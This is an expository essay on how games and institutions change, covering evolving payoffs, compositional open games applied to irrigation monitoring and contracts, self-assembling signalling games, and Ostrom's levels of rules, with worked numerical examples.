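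All this relies on players who care about future rounds. If people meet only once and consider only their current payoffs, cooperators still die out when defection gives a higher payoff in every game. Players may also not know which game they are in. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) found that some stochastic games support cooperation only if players know the current state exactly, while others produce the most cooperation when players know nothing about it. The basic result does not seem to be limited to two-game examples. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) also found that letting past actions change the game can greatly reduce the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation to evolve.

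### Payoffs that evolve

Hilbe and colleagues specify both games in advance, along with the rule for moving between them. Biologists have also studied populations in which the payoffs mutate and evolve by natural selection. In *The Evolution of Payoff Matrices*, Akçay and Roughgarden (2011) found that a population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can be invaded by mutants who alter the payoffs to give their partners an incentive to cooperate.

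A payment in Ostrom's meadow shows how this could happen. Suppose one herder pays a partner 2 for holding back. If the payer overgrazes, the partner gets −1 + 2 = 1 by holding back and 0 by overgrazing, so the partner holds back. The payer makes 11 − 2 = 9, while two ordinary herders would both overgraze and make nothing. Payers therefore do better and become more common. The partner also gains, making 1 instead of 0, unlike the herder in the earlier example who gave way to a threat.

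The outcome is unequal, and in Akçay and Roughgarden's model the new game resembles hawk–dove, also called Chicken. They also found that several payoff tables can persist in one population, so different pairs of animals may play different games. NIMBioS's *Providing incentives to cooperate can turn swords into plowshares* explains that the process requires animals that can recognise their payoffs and react to them. An animal that always defected would never earn the incentive, so the mutant would gain nothing by offering it.

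In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) reached a much gloomier result with a different kind of mutation. Their players meet repeatedly and remember only the last round. A player incurs a cost C by cooperating and gets a benefit B when the other player cooperates. Mutations raise or lower a player's own B and C together. Stewart and Plotkin give the example of marine bacteria that share molecules that collect iron. A mutation that lets a bacterium absorb more of the iron also uses more of its energy.

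In the main simulation, the benefit B starts at 3 and the cost C at 1, with B = 1.25C + 1.75 throughout. Most of the population cooperates at first, so most players earn B − C. This payoff increases with C, so mutants with higher costs and benefits spread. But as they spread, the ratio of benefit to cost falls, and this ratio determines whether cooperation can resist defectors. The last two columns below, calculated with Stewart and Plotkin's formulas, give the share of cooperative strategies, and of defecting ones, that no mutant strategy can profitably invade.

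| Cost C | Benefit B | Mutual cooperation pays | B/C | Secure cooperative strategies | Secure defecting strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 71% | 13% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 26% | 27% |
| 25 | 33 | 8 | 1.32 | 13% | 35% |

From the first row to the last, mutual cooperation becomes four times as valuable but much harder to sustain. In the simulations, defection took over and the population's average payoff often fell. Each mutation helps the player who has it while others are still cooperating, but the accumulated changes make exploitation too tempting for cooperation to last.

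Stewart and Plotkin then let a further mutation return part of the lost benefit to cooperators who meet defectors. If that part is greater than C/B, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes Chicken. The population first collapsed into defection as before, but then the recovered share rose to its maximum and most players began taking turns, one cooperating while the other defected. At the values in the second row, a player who alternates gets 8 in one round and 8 − 5 = 3 in the next, an average of 5.5. Two players who always cooperated would get only 3 each, so the loss of mutual cooperation does not leave alternating players worse off in this version.

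The collapse also depends on how costs and benefits are linked. Cooperation stayed stable when mutations raised the benefit without changing the cost. It became more common when costs rose faster than benefits, because cooperators then earn more by having lower costs, and so selection pushes costs down.

*Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) models two predators hunting the same herd and shows evolving payoffs removing a dilemma altogether. Each predator can stalk, which is cautious and takes little effort, or chase, which takes twice the effort but stirs up the herd and helps the partner make a kill. Larger predators need more food, but the size of the prey they can catch grows much faster than their appetite. Király and colleagues measure size so that a predator of size 1 catches exactly as much as it can eat.

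At size 0.8, the predators are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets about 0.04 if both chase and −0.03 if both stalk, but stalking is better whatever the partner does. Larger predators do better, so the predators get larger over time. Above size 1, a successful hunter leaves scraps for an unsuccessful partner, so failure does less harm and the game becomes Chicken, with some predators stalking and some chasing. Above about 1.41, one kill feeds both animals, and chasing replaces stalking. If the predators start smaller than about 0.58, they shrink instead and never enter the Prisoner's Dilemma.

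The good outcome is rather fragile. With the example's success rates and costs, a predator of size 1.5 whose partner chases gets a payoff of 0.66 whether it chases or stalks. Chasing wins only because it does better with the occasional partner that stalks. Király and colleagues say that other versions of the model do not always end this way, and they offer the example to illustrate a method, not to describe real lions.

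### When a richer game helps

Cooperating populations move into richer games in both the stochastic game and Stewart and Plotkin's model, but cooperation emerges in the first and collapses in the second. In the stochastic game, the benefit rises from 1.2 to 2 while the cost stays at 1, and a defection sends both players back to the poor game. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, the cost rises along with the benefit, and a player who defects keeps the higher benefit.

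Both differences seem to matter. Stewart and Plotkin's own variation, in which only the benefit rises, shows that higher rewards need not undermine cooperation, and Hilbe and colleagues' results show that permanently high rewards may do little to create it. Changing the game helps most when it makes cooperation more worthwhile and players know that they will lose the improvement if they defect. Sadekar and colleagues' model has neither feature built in. Its tables spread because of their payoffs in the current population, so changing games strengthens whatever behaviour already has the advantage.

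### Groups that set a rule and grow

None of these players make agreements with each other. Powers's simulation of rewards and punishments is closer to how people make institutions, because its groups set a rule by averaging their members' preferences. It is based on an earlier model from *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation*, which Powers and Laurent Lehmann published in 2013. In the earlier model, groups decide how much of their public good to spend on punishing defectors, and spend the rest on improvements such as irrigation, which allow the land to support more people. The rule therefore affects the size of the group as well as its behaviour.

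Cooperators get back less of what they contribute in a larger group. If a group grows from 15 people to 150, a cooperator's own share of each contribution falls to a tenth of what it was. A successful group grows, and as it grows it depends more on its rule. Powers and Lehmann found conditions under which cooperation, punishment and population all grew together, turning small groups into large societies.

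Under the equations in Powers's later simulation, punishment also needs a minimum number of cooperators to be effective. Cooperators produce the resources used for punishment, and the group divides the punishment among the defectors. If a group of 15 spends a tenth of its public good on punishment, eight cooperators can take only about 0.09 from each of the seven defectors, which is less than the 0.1 each defector saved by not contributing. Nine cooperators can take about 0.12 from each of six defectors, so cooperators then do better than defectors.

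This is a tipping point near one half, like the one in the copying model, though the two figures are close only by coincidence. The important difference is that the group can move this one. If its members agree to spend a fifth of the public good on punishment, six cooperators are enough. But spending more on punishment leaves less for irrigation, so a group that lowers the tipping point may also slow its own growth.

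*Mathematical Models of the Evolution of Institutions* (Gavrilets and Currie, 2023) places Powers and Lehmann's model among those in which rules emerge by agreement or bargaining. It contrasts these with models that leave out what happens inside a group. In a simulation by Peter Turchin and colleagues, for example, each society has up to ten institutional traits that help it win battles and hold together. The traits change at random and are easier to lose than to gain. They became more common only when societies competed. Such competition can explain why useful institutions spread, but not how people came up with them.

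### Which of these changes are institutional?

Powers and Lehmann's groups change a rule that people could write down and enforce, which is institutional change even under Hurwicz's narrow definition. Király and colleagues' predators change games because their bodies change, which is closer to a change in what Hurwicz called the environment. Sadekar and colleagues' tables could represent either, since a player who copies one might be adopting a neighbour's tenancy agreement or just the neighbour's tastes.

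In a stochastic game, the rule that connects a rich meadow to a poor one is a better candidate for a new institution than the move between them. The rule is sometimes natural, as when overgrazed grass takes years to recover, but Hilbe and colleagues point out that people can also design such feedback. A village might close its meadow for a season after anyone overgrazes it, and reopen it when everyone has kept to the limit elsewhere. The institution would change when the villagers adopted this rule, and would stay the same each time the meadow closed or reopened. To model the rule's adoption, a theorist would need a space whose members are whole stochastic games.

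## How can large institutions be built out of small games?

Each of the 144 ordinal games has two players, two choices per player and one stage, but real rules often add a player, a choice or a stage. A village that hires someone to watch the meadow adds a player, and a village that closes the meadow after anyone overgrazes adds a stage. Some theorists therefore work with a second kind of space, in which small games combine into larger ones. Two games can connect in this space if one can feed into the other, even if their payoffs are very different. An institution changes when people add, remove or replace one of the small games.

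### Three Prisoner's Dilemmas in one game

In *Composition of Games as a Model for the Evolution of Social Institutions*, Andras (2020) builds games from four kinds of block. A decision block represents one participant's choice, which may be partly random. An aggregation block applies a rule that turns several decisions into new ones. For example, local authorities with different priorities for a waste incinerator, such as creating jobs or limiting pollution, negotiate limits on where it can go. A splitting block turns one decision into several, as when a community association agrees to hold a parade and then has to decide who will run it and who will provide security. An impact block changes what a participant has, for example by adding to their resources.

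A diagram of blocks is a valid game if each block receives inputs it can handle and every participant who enters the game leaves with a result, even if that result is no change.

Andras's main example starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. Three players play this game in all three pairs. Each player makes one choice that applies to both of their games, and an aggregation block adds the two payoffs. In another version, a second aggregation block rewrites the totals.

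| Number of defectors | Joined game: each cooperator | Joined game: each defector | Rewritten game: each cooperator | Rewritten game: each defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 | – | 7.5 | – |
| 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | −2 − 2 = −4 | 4 − 1 = 3 | −5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | – | −1 − 1 = −2 | – | −2 |

(The −5 seems to be a slip, because the multiplier that Andras lists for it gives −4. Defection is the dominant choice with either number.)

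Joining the games doubles the stakes but otherwise leaves the dilemma the same, so cooperation is no more attractive than before. In the original game, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the joined game, the gain is always 2, because a player who defects gets 8 instead of 6, 3 instead of 1, or −2 instead of −4.

Andras nevertheless found more cooperation in the joined game than in the two-player game. The simulated agents wander at random across a flat area and play with others nearby, in pairs or in threes. Each agent has an inherited probability of cooperating. It uses 1 unit of resources per turn to stay alive, and reproduces at the age of 60 turns if it has enough resources. Agents with more resources have more offspring, which start near their parent and cooperate with nearly the same probability. Andras ran about 20 simulations of each game for up to 1,200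 turns and compared the last 400 turns. Cooperation was lowest in the two-player game, higher in the joined game, and highest in the rewritten game. Population sizes relative to their starting values followed the same order, and the average resources of cooperators followed the reverse order.

Andras takes the results as a sign that more complex institutions can support more cooperation, but the three games differ in too many other ways to show this. The rewritten game raises the reward for full cooperation from 6 to 7.5, but also the lone defector's payoff from 8 to 10. Andras also multiplied all the payoffs by a number between 0.3 and 3.5 that depended on the game, to stop populations from dying out or growing too fast. Since the deduction for staying alive is always 1, the multiplier affects how easily a cooperator survives being exploited.

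The measure of cooperation may favour groups of three as well. Andras counts the agents who take part in a mutually cooperative interaction, and checks every pair within a group of three. If one such pair is enough for an agent to count, the measure rises with group size even when behaviour stays the same. If half the agents cooperated at random, 25 per cent would count in pairs and 37.5 per cent in threes. A fairer test would use one multiplier throughout, measure how often agents choose to cooperate, and give the two-player game the same increase in rewards.

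The blocks are more useful than the simulations because they let a theorist describe an institution that grows by adding a participant or another round of decisions. But Andras designed both of the larger games by hand and acknowledges that he has no general method for finding new blocks that fit an existing game. He suggests that one can be found in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things connect.

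### How an open game works

Ghani, Hedges and colleagues had already used category theory in *Compositional Game Theory* (2016) to define open games, which have inputs and outputs that can connect to other games. A basic difficulty they had to overcome was that the equilibria of a large game are not simply the equilibria of its parts put together. For example, one person controlling both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would make them cooperate, but two separate players defect. Repeating the game with the same two players can also create cooperative equilibria that no single round has.

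Their solution is to leave the payoffs out of the part. An open game describes how the players inside it would respond to any payoffs that might come from outside. It has four connections. Two carry information forward, bringing in information about earlier events and sending out the players' choices. The other two carry payoffs backward, into the game from whatever happens next and out of it to earlier players. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) explains that the backward lines in a diagram of an open game represent the players' reasoning about how the world might react to their moves.

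Ghani and colleagues illustrate the fourth connection with a bottle of champagne. Suppose you give part of your bonus to a friend who knows about champagne, to buy you a bottle. Your friend sees the money, chooses a shop, and hands over the bottle. The bottle is both the result of your friend's game and your payoff. You can decide how much to give without a model of the whole wine trade, as long as you know what your friend would bring back for each amount.

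In symbols, let x be what the players observe, y what they choose, and r the payoff that comes back. An open game consists of a set of possible plans and three rules:

- The play rule P(σ, x) gives the choice y that follows when the players use plan σ after observing x.
- The coplay rule C(σ, x, r) gives the payoff that the game passes back to earlier players.
- The best-response rule says which plans are best, given x and a function k, where k(y) is the payoff that each choice y would bring.

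If game G comes first and game H second, and the players in H use plan τ, then the players in G face the payoffs

k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y))).

We find the value of a choice y by following it forward through H to the final result and then carrying the payoff back. A plan for the whole game is an equilibrium if each player's part is a best response to the payoffs they face.

Chicken shows how the same part can behave differently in different surroundings. The first driver's open game is very simple. It takes in the payoffs of swerving and keeping straight, and the driver picks the higher one. With the ranks used earlier, the payoffs depend on the second driver's plan:

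| Second driver's plan | First driver's payoff for swerving | First driver's payoff for keeping straight | First driver's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 3 | 4 | keep straight |
| Always keep straight | 2 | 1 | swerve |
| Do the opposite of the first driver | 2 | 4 | keep straight |

If the drivers choose at the same time, only the first two plans are possible. The third also becomes possible if the second driver can see what the first has done. The modeller can make this change without altering either driver, by changing one connection so that the first driver's choice becomes the second driver's information.

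All three rows are Nash equilibria when the second driver moves last. In the middle one, the first driver swerves because the second threatens to keep straight whatever happens. But if the first driver ignored the threat, the second would do better to swerve, getting 2 instead of 1. The row still counts as a Nash equilibrium because the definition only requires the second driver to respond well to what the first driver actually does. Game theorists have stricter definitions that exclude such threats, but Ghani and colleagues used the ordinary one in their first version.

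That version also left out random choices, so Matching Pennies had no equilibrium in it. In *Bayesian open games*, Bolt, Hedges and Zahn considered the version not expressive enough for many economic uses, and added chance events, players who randomise, and players who do not know everything about the game.

### Four ways to join games

Hedges and Zahn also worked with Seth Frey and Joshua Tan to present open games to social scientists. Frey and colleagues describe four ways to build larger games and say there are others.

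Ghani and colleagues give an example that uses two of the ways to combine games, sequence and parallel play. A tyre monopolist sets its price, then two car makers see the price and decide at the same time how many cars to make. The tyre maker's game and the car makers' games are combined in sequence, while the car makers' games are combined in parallel.

Substitution means replacing one part with another that has the same kinds of inputs and outputs. Frey and colleagues use it in a four-stage model of a carbon market, in which firms receive permits to pollute, produce goods, trade spare permits, and produce again. A modeller could replace an auction of the first permits with a free handout and keep the other three stages, or write the production stage once and use it twice. On its own, a production stage involves no strategy, because a firm can decide what to do without knowing its rivals'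 decisions. Once a resale stage follows it, the firm also has to consider how much its spare permits will sell for. Researchers who study each stage separately can miss such effects.

In branching, the result of one game determines which game the players enter next. In a sequence, people play both of two connected games, but after a branch they play only one. The result of one game can therefore be another game, so branching is the most direct way to represent a choice of institution.

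### Sharing water in Nepal

Frey and colleagues' most detailed example concerns farmers who share an irrigation canal, and draws on comparisons of hundreds of small systems in Nepal. To stop farmers at the head of the canal from taking most of the water, some communities take turns and others appoint a monitor. They may pay the monitor a fixed fee, a share of the crop, or the fines.

The basic part is a single farmer, who receives water, either opens the gate a little or floods the field, and passes the remaining water to the next farmer. Three copies in sequence make a canal. In the paper's supplement, Frey and colleagues start the canal with 10 units of water. A farmer who uses water responsibly takes 2 units, and a farmer who floods takes 5, or whatever is left if there are fewer than 5.

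| | Farmer 1 | Farmer 2 | Farmer 3 | Water left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use water responsibly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All flood | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When everyone uses water responsibly, each farmer gets 2 but could get 5 by flooding, so this is not an equilibrium. Everyone flooding is an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing. The third farmer gets nothing from either choice when the first two flood, so there is a second equilibrium in which the first two flood and the third uses water responsibly.

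The modellers then add a monitor, who can work or shirk. Working uses up 1 unit, but a working monitor takes 20 per cent of each farmer's water. Anyone who floods loses another 70 per cent, which goes back into the canal. A responsible farmer now keeps 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 units, while a farmer who floods keeps only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If all three farmers are responsible, the monitor collects 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 units and has 0.2 left after subtracting the 1 unit for working. A monitor who shirks gets nothing. No player can gain by changing only their own choice, so honest monitoring and responsible use form an equilibrium.

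Both the pay and the punishment are needed to achieve this. Without the punishment, a farmer who floods keeps 5 × 0.8 = 4 units even when the monitor works, and so continues to flood. Without the pay, the punishment would still deter farmers if the monitor worked, because they would keep 1.5 units by flooding and 2 by being responsible. But the monitor would spend 1 unit on working and get nothing for it, so the monitor would not work and no one would be punished. With these numbers, the monitor's share has to be at least a sixth, and if it is 20 per cent, the punishment has to be at least 48 per cent.

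Frey and colleagues tried many such additions and found that no single one ensured equal and responsible use. In the most common equilibrium, the farmer at the head of the canal still took too much. They conclude that a fair outcome needs a careful combination of incentives, and that their fairer arrangements were also more complex. They note that the result applies to only one season. Farmers who meet every year might manage with simpler arrangements.

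The supplement also includes versions in which one of the farmers is the monitor, and the outcome depends on which one. In one pair of games, Frey and colleagues gave four farmers 9 units of water, and made monitoring free but unpaid. When the last farmer was the monitor, it was not an equilibrium for the first two to flood while the monitor shirked, because the last farmer could get 2 units instead of 0 by starting to monitor. The same flooding was an equilibrium when the first farmer was the monitor, because that farmer already had plenty of water and would only have been enforcing a rule against their own flooding.

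A high enough wage can make up for this. Frey and colleagues examined a game that started with 8 units of water, in which the first farmer received a fifth of everyone's water for working as monitor. They checked all 32 combinations of choices and found one equilibrium, in which the monitor worked and all four farmers were responsible. When working reduced the first farmer's payoff by 0.2 units and the wage added only 0.1, the farmer did better to shirk, getting 2 units instead of 1.9.

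An ordinary payoff table can represent most of these games, but each new rule changes much of the table. Adding an outside monitor to three farmers raises the number of outcomes from 8 to 16, and the number of payoffs from 24 to 64. A modeller who then changes the cost of monitoring has to correct the payoffs in 8 outcomes, and changing the punishment affects 7. If the farmers draw lots for the job of monitor, one table is no longer enough, because the farmer who gets the job has four combinations of choices and each of the others has two. With open games, the modeller starts with a random draw that branches to a version of the canal game for each possible monitor.

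### Choosing the game that comes next

In Frey and colleagues' last example, a player inside the model chooses the rules, whereas the researchers chose them in the irrigation example. Hurwicz, who defined institutions as families of game forms, had imagined a landlord and a worker whose arrangement depends on earlier stages of decision-making. In Frey and colleagues' version, a decision maker first chooses whether the worker will earn a fixed wage or be paid by results. The landlord and the worker then play the chosen game, in which the worker decides how hard to work. The decision maker considers how hard the worker would try under each arrangement and what technology is available, since a fixed wage works better if the landlord can see how hard the worker is working.

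Frey and colleagues give the structure of this model without a numerical example, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose hard work costs the worker 2 and produces a crop worth 10, while slack work costs nothing and produces a crop worth 4. Payment by results gives the worker half the crop. The wage is 4, and a landlord who can see the worker's effort pays it only for hard work.

| Arrangement | Worker's effort | Worker gets | Landlord gets |
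|---|---|---|---|
| Half the crop | hard | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 |
| Wage, effort hidden | slack | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Wage, effort visible | hard | 4 − 2 = 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

A decision maker who favours the landlord would choose payment by results when effort is hidden, and a wage when it is visible. One who favours the worker would do the opposite. A new way of observing work could therefore change the institution even if nobody's preferences changed, and the direction of the change would depend on whom the decision maker favoured.

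The decision maker could also be a committee or an electorate. Because this part of the model has defined inputs and outputs, a modeller could replace one person with a vote without changing either labour arrangement. Frey and colleagues say that their approach "consummates" Hurwicz's vision for modelling how policies come about. That is a bit generous, because the decision maker can choose only from arrangements the modeller has already written, so nobody in the model invents sharecropping. But their approach does make sharecropping much easier for the modeller to add, since any arrangement with matching inputs and outputs will fit.

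### Too many equilibria

Frey and colleagues admit that open games do not remove any formal limit of classical game theory, make equilibria faster to find, or reduce their number. A large game may still have dozens or hundreds of equilibria. Ten separate Stag Hunts played in parallel have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pure equilibria, and drawing them as ten boxes in a diagram does not change that number. Joining games in sequence can also add equilibria. Chicken went from two pure equilibria to three when the second driver could watch the first.

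In a preprint, Frey and colleagues called their method "a representational advance". In the published version, they call it "more than a representational advance", because making larger institutions practical to describe also raises new questions about them. The preprint's description fits their examples better. The irrigation results follow from a few lines of arithmetic, and the software mostly saves the modeller from repeating that arithmetic for each new variant of the game. This is still useful, because few people would work through a dozen kinds of monitor by hand.

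Open games also lack a theory of how people move from one game to another. The rules for joining them determine only which combinations make sense. To predict which part people will add next, a theorist has to supply the same assumptions about preferences and control that Frey and Atkisson needed, and consider far more possible moves.

### Contracts made of clauses

Tan's doctoral thesis, *Institutions under composition* (2022), takes the method further. Tan wants to make designing institutions more like engineering, and applies open games to contracts because lawyers already build contracts from standard parts. With Zahn and Megan Ma, Tan wrote Clause2Game, a program in which each clause is an open game and a contract is a combination of clauses.

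Some clauses are trivial. A clause about where the seller delivers the goods only determines how much each side pays for transport. But a modeller who looked only at an inspection clause would misjudge what it does, because its effect depends on things outside it. In the version that favours the seller, the buyer can reject faulty goods, but the seller then decides whether they are faulty and, if so, has to replace them or refund the price. Taken alone, the clause gives the seller no reason to admit a fault. The seller might still admit one because of a warranty elsewhere in the contract, a law on product quality, or the hope of selling to the same buyer again.

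Tan's main example is a standard contract for the sale of goods from Lawgood, a legal drafting service. The contract offers two to four versions of most clauses, which combine into 995,328 possible contracts. Twelve clauses listed in the thesis alone produce 248,832 combinations. Tan plots a sample of the models by the contract's word count and by how far it favours one side, measured by the average gap between the seller's and buyer's payoffs across all equilibria.

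This collection could combine both kinds of space. If two contracts count as neighbours when they differ in one clause, a contract made from the twelve listed clauses has 23 neighbours. Negotiators could move between contracts one clause at a time, much as Frey and Atkisson's players swap one pair of ranks. Tan suggests grouping contracts with similar equilibria to help people navigate the collection, but does not model negotiators moving through it.

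Tan also describes several limits. Someone with legal knowledge has to build each clause by hand. The program can test for Nash equilibria and some stricter kinds, but it has trouble with others, including evolutionarily stable strategies, which resist invasion by rare mutants. This makes it harder to combine open games with evolutionary models of changing games. Partly because of the limits of open games, the second half of the thesis is about software and standards for running online communities.

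### Open games in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has gone mainly into software and theory. CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) describes changes to a program for analysing open games. The original program checks whether a given set of plans is an equilibrium. The new version lets several simulated players learn their plans, and the institute applied it to firms that adjust their prices in response to competitors. Learning could help when a game has too many equilibria, because it usually leads to only some of them, though which ones may depend on how the players learn.

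*A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) extends open games to approximate equilibria, in which players may make choices slightly worse than their best option. *Monetary Macro Accounting Theory* (2025) proposes using open games to model money and double-entry accounting. *Game Petri Nets* (2026) joins games in a different way. The outcome of one game is a token that enables other games, much as a building permit allows construction to begin. The paper treats open games as a complement that can describe how information flows inside each game. A theory of institutions could use these tools, but none of the four works explains how a particular institution arose.

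### Games that join without a designer

In every example so far, a modeller has connected the parts, but many institutions grew without anyone planning the whole. *Self-assembling Games* (Barrett and Skyrms, 2017) shows that some games can also join by trial and error.

Barrett and Skyrms study signalling games, which David Lewis introduced along with his account of conventions. A sender sees something that a receiver cannot, and sends a signal. The receiver then acts, and both get a reward if the action suits the situation. The signals mean nothing at first. Barrett and Skyrms suggest that many begin as accidental cues. For example, an animal bares its teeth because it is about to bite, others learn to back off, and baring teeth becomes a threat in its own right.

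Learning works like drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each situation, with balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls that stand for actions. The sender draws a ball and sends that signal, then the receiver draws a ball and takes that action. After a success, each puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind, so the choices that worked become more likely.

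Signalling games can form chains. An animal that has learned to respond to an alarm call may repeat it, and others that did not see the predator then respond to the repeated call. Chains can also cross species, as when vervet monkeys respond to the alarm calls of starlings. A long chain can take a very long time to form if all the players have to learn from scratch, but players who have already learned to signal in simpler settings can form one quickly.

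Different games can also be combined. In one simulation, Barrett and Skyrms take a game whose players have learned to add two numbers from 0 to 5, and feed its results into a game whose players have learned to tell which of two numbers is larger. The players of the second game cannot interpret the sums at first, because they learned with different inputs. An extra set of urns translates between the games, and successful translations gradually become more common. After 100,000 plays, the combined game typically gave the right answer about 94 per cent of the time, and it did so more than 90 per cent of the time in all 1,000 runs.

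Reusing an old game can be much faster than learning a new one. In another simulation, the receiver had to take one action if two senders both saw a 1, and a different action otherwise. After a million plays, 62 per cent of runs had a success rate above 90 per cent. When players who had already learned this rule met the same problem with new inputs, 61 per cent of runs reached that level after 100,000 plays. Barrett and Skyrms compare this transfer with an experiment in which macaques took about fifty days to learn to add with one set of symbols, and ten days with a second set.

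Similarly, villagers who already gather when a bell rings could start using it to call meetings about the canal, and those meetings may later produce rules about water. Nobody would have to plan this sequence. But Barrett and Skyrms specify in advance which game receives which inputs, so they explain how two connected games come to work together and say less about why those two became connected. They think the approach would extend to other cases, such as a public goods game joined to a bargaining game, but they model only signalling.

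Signalling games are also an easy case, because sender and receiver succeed or fail together, so neither has a reason to resist the connection. The irrigation monitor is a harder case, because two of the three farmers would be better off without it. The farmers get 5, 5 and 0 units of water before the monitor arrives, and 1.6 each afterwards. If trial and error rewarded each farmer separately, the two who lost water would have good reason to get rid of the monitor.

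## Who decides and enforces a change of game?

The three farmers on the canal would disagree about hiring a monitor, because the first two would lose water and the third would gain it. The first two would block the monitor in a majority vote, but the canal would get one if the third farmer had the final say. The farmers have the same preferences between games in both cases, but end up in different games because they use different aggregation rules to turn those preferences into one choice.

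They could also disagree about the aggregation rule. The first two would favour majority voting, and the third would favour almost any other rule. To settle that, they need a rule for choosing aggregation rules, and they may disagree about that too. This regress arises in every model of changing games, and the modeller has to stop it somewhere. Frey and Atkisson stop it by putting one player in permanent control, and Powers by having groups average their members' preferences. No one in either model can change these arrangements.

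### Ostrom's levels of rules

Ostrom's framework sorts these decisions into levels. At the operational level, people act under existing rules, as when a farmer decides how far to open a gate. At the collective-choice level, they make the operational rules, for example at a meeting about whether to hire a monitor. At the constitutional level, they decide who may attend that meeting and how many votes a proposal needs. The same farmers may act at all three levels in one week. *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* calls the collective-choice level the policy level, and notes that the framework applies to settings as varied as courtrooms, corporate boardrooms and the family dinner table.

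Ostrom and Basurto (2011), in *Crafting analytical tools to study institutional change*, build the link between levels into their definition of a rule. A limit on water use counts as a rule only if it comes from a rule-making situation and people monitor and punish violations. Otherwise it is at most a norm, which people follow because they value it or because others might find out if they broke it.

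They also list what happens where a given type of rule is missing. People can then do anything physically possible, and keep whatever they can take and defend. Each person acts independently, and physical facts determine how their actions combine. The regress therefore ends in a situation with no rules, where only what people can do and what they want matter.

Levels make the regress easier to handle, because a theorist can hold the constitution fixed while studying how a meeting chooses a rule, but they don't explain why anyone obeys the constitution. Authorities also don't always form a single hierarchy. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, describes polycentric systems, in which authorities with overlapping jurisdictions jointly determine what each may do. A farmers' association, a village council and a ministry might all claim the right to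 decide about the monitor, and the next game would depend on how they settled their claims.

### Is it all one large game?

If choosing a game is itself a move, a theorist can write the choice, the chosen game and all later choices as one large game with fixed rules. On this view, people who seem to change games only reach a different part of the game they were already playing, so a space of games is unnecessary.

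Carmona models a whole society in this way, as a single stochastic game. In one example, two farmers and a guardian live on an island where the weather lets one farmer produce three loaves in odd periods and the other three in even periods. A farmer's satisfaction is the square root of the number of loaves eaten. Farmers who keep all their bread have a satisfaction of √3, or about 1.73, in good periods and zero in bad ones, an average of about 0.87. If whoever has bread gives one loaf to the other farmer and one to the guardian, each farmer has a satisfaction of 1 in every period. The guardian is strong enough to impose this division, but the rules of the game don't require it. Sharing is one of many possible patterns of play, so islanders who start to share are changing their behaviour within the same game.

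This objection is formally correct. One reply is that the large game is too hard to use. If two players could reach any of the 144 ordinal games, a plan for the large game would have to specify a choice in each of them. Even players who ignore everything that happened earlier would then have 2¹⁴⁴ plans each, which is more than 10⁴³. Theorists have ways to solve such games without listing every plan, but Frey and Atkisson's players don't need them, because they compare only the current game with its neighbours. Carmona accepts that it is sometimes more natural to take a rule's consequences as given than to model everyone who brings them about. Anyone who replies that the large game is too hard to use still concedes that it could represent everything the space can. The reply also depends on an assumption about people, since the problem is small only because the players never look more than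 one step ahead.

Separate games also make institutions easier to compare. Hurwicz wanted economists to treat institutions as variables, or even as unknowns, instead of as fixed. With separate games, a theorist can keep the three farmers' preferences the same and compare the canal with and without a monitor. The large game allows the same comparison, but the theorist first has to find the branch or pattern of play that corresponds to each arrangement. The comparison shows how people would fare under each institution, but not which one they would adopt.

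I find the reply about foresight more convincing.

In a standard large game, every player knows every branch that could follow, but people who change a rule often don't. Ostrom and Basurto report that farmers who design their own irrigation rules cannot foresee all the effects and have to keep adjusting them. In Bali, the Indonesian government required farmers to grow more rice, and experts recommended varieties that allowed three crops a year. The farmers gave up their old planting schedule, and disastrous pest outbreaks followed. The experts discovered only then that the old system had helped to control pests.

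In *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, the economist Abhinay Muthoo and the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle discuss reading a game either as an exact description of what is physically possible or as a model of the situation as the participants perceive it. The large game fits the first reading and a space of games fits the second, since people can enter a new game when they discover a possibility they had not considered. But the theorist then has to explain what players do when something they thought impossible happens, and Muthoo and Shepsle found little guidance on this in the literature. The second reading also doesn't support a space of games where people look ahead to changes of game, as they often do when a constitution is at stake.

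### When players fear the next change

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2012) models players who look ahead. Each institution in the model determines the players' payoffs and who has the power to choose the next institution. One example has an elite, a middle class and three possible institutions. The numbers below are invented, but each group ranks the institutions as in the original.

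| | Elite's yearly payoff | Middle class's yearly payoff | Who chooses next year's institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute monarchy | 5 | 2 | elite |
| Constitutional monarchy | 7 | 5 | middle class |
| Democracy | 3 | 8 | middle class |

Suppose the country starts as an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy. But once the middle class has power, it will move on to democracy and stay there. So the elite is choosing between a payoff of 5 every year and a payoff of 7 for one year followed by 3 every year after that.

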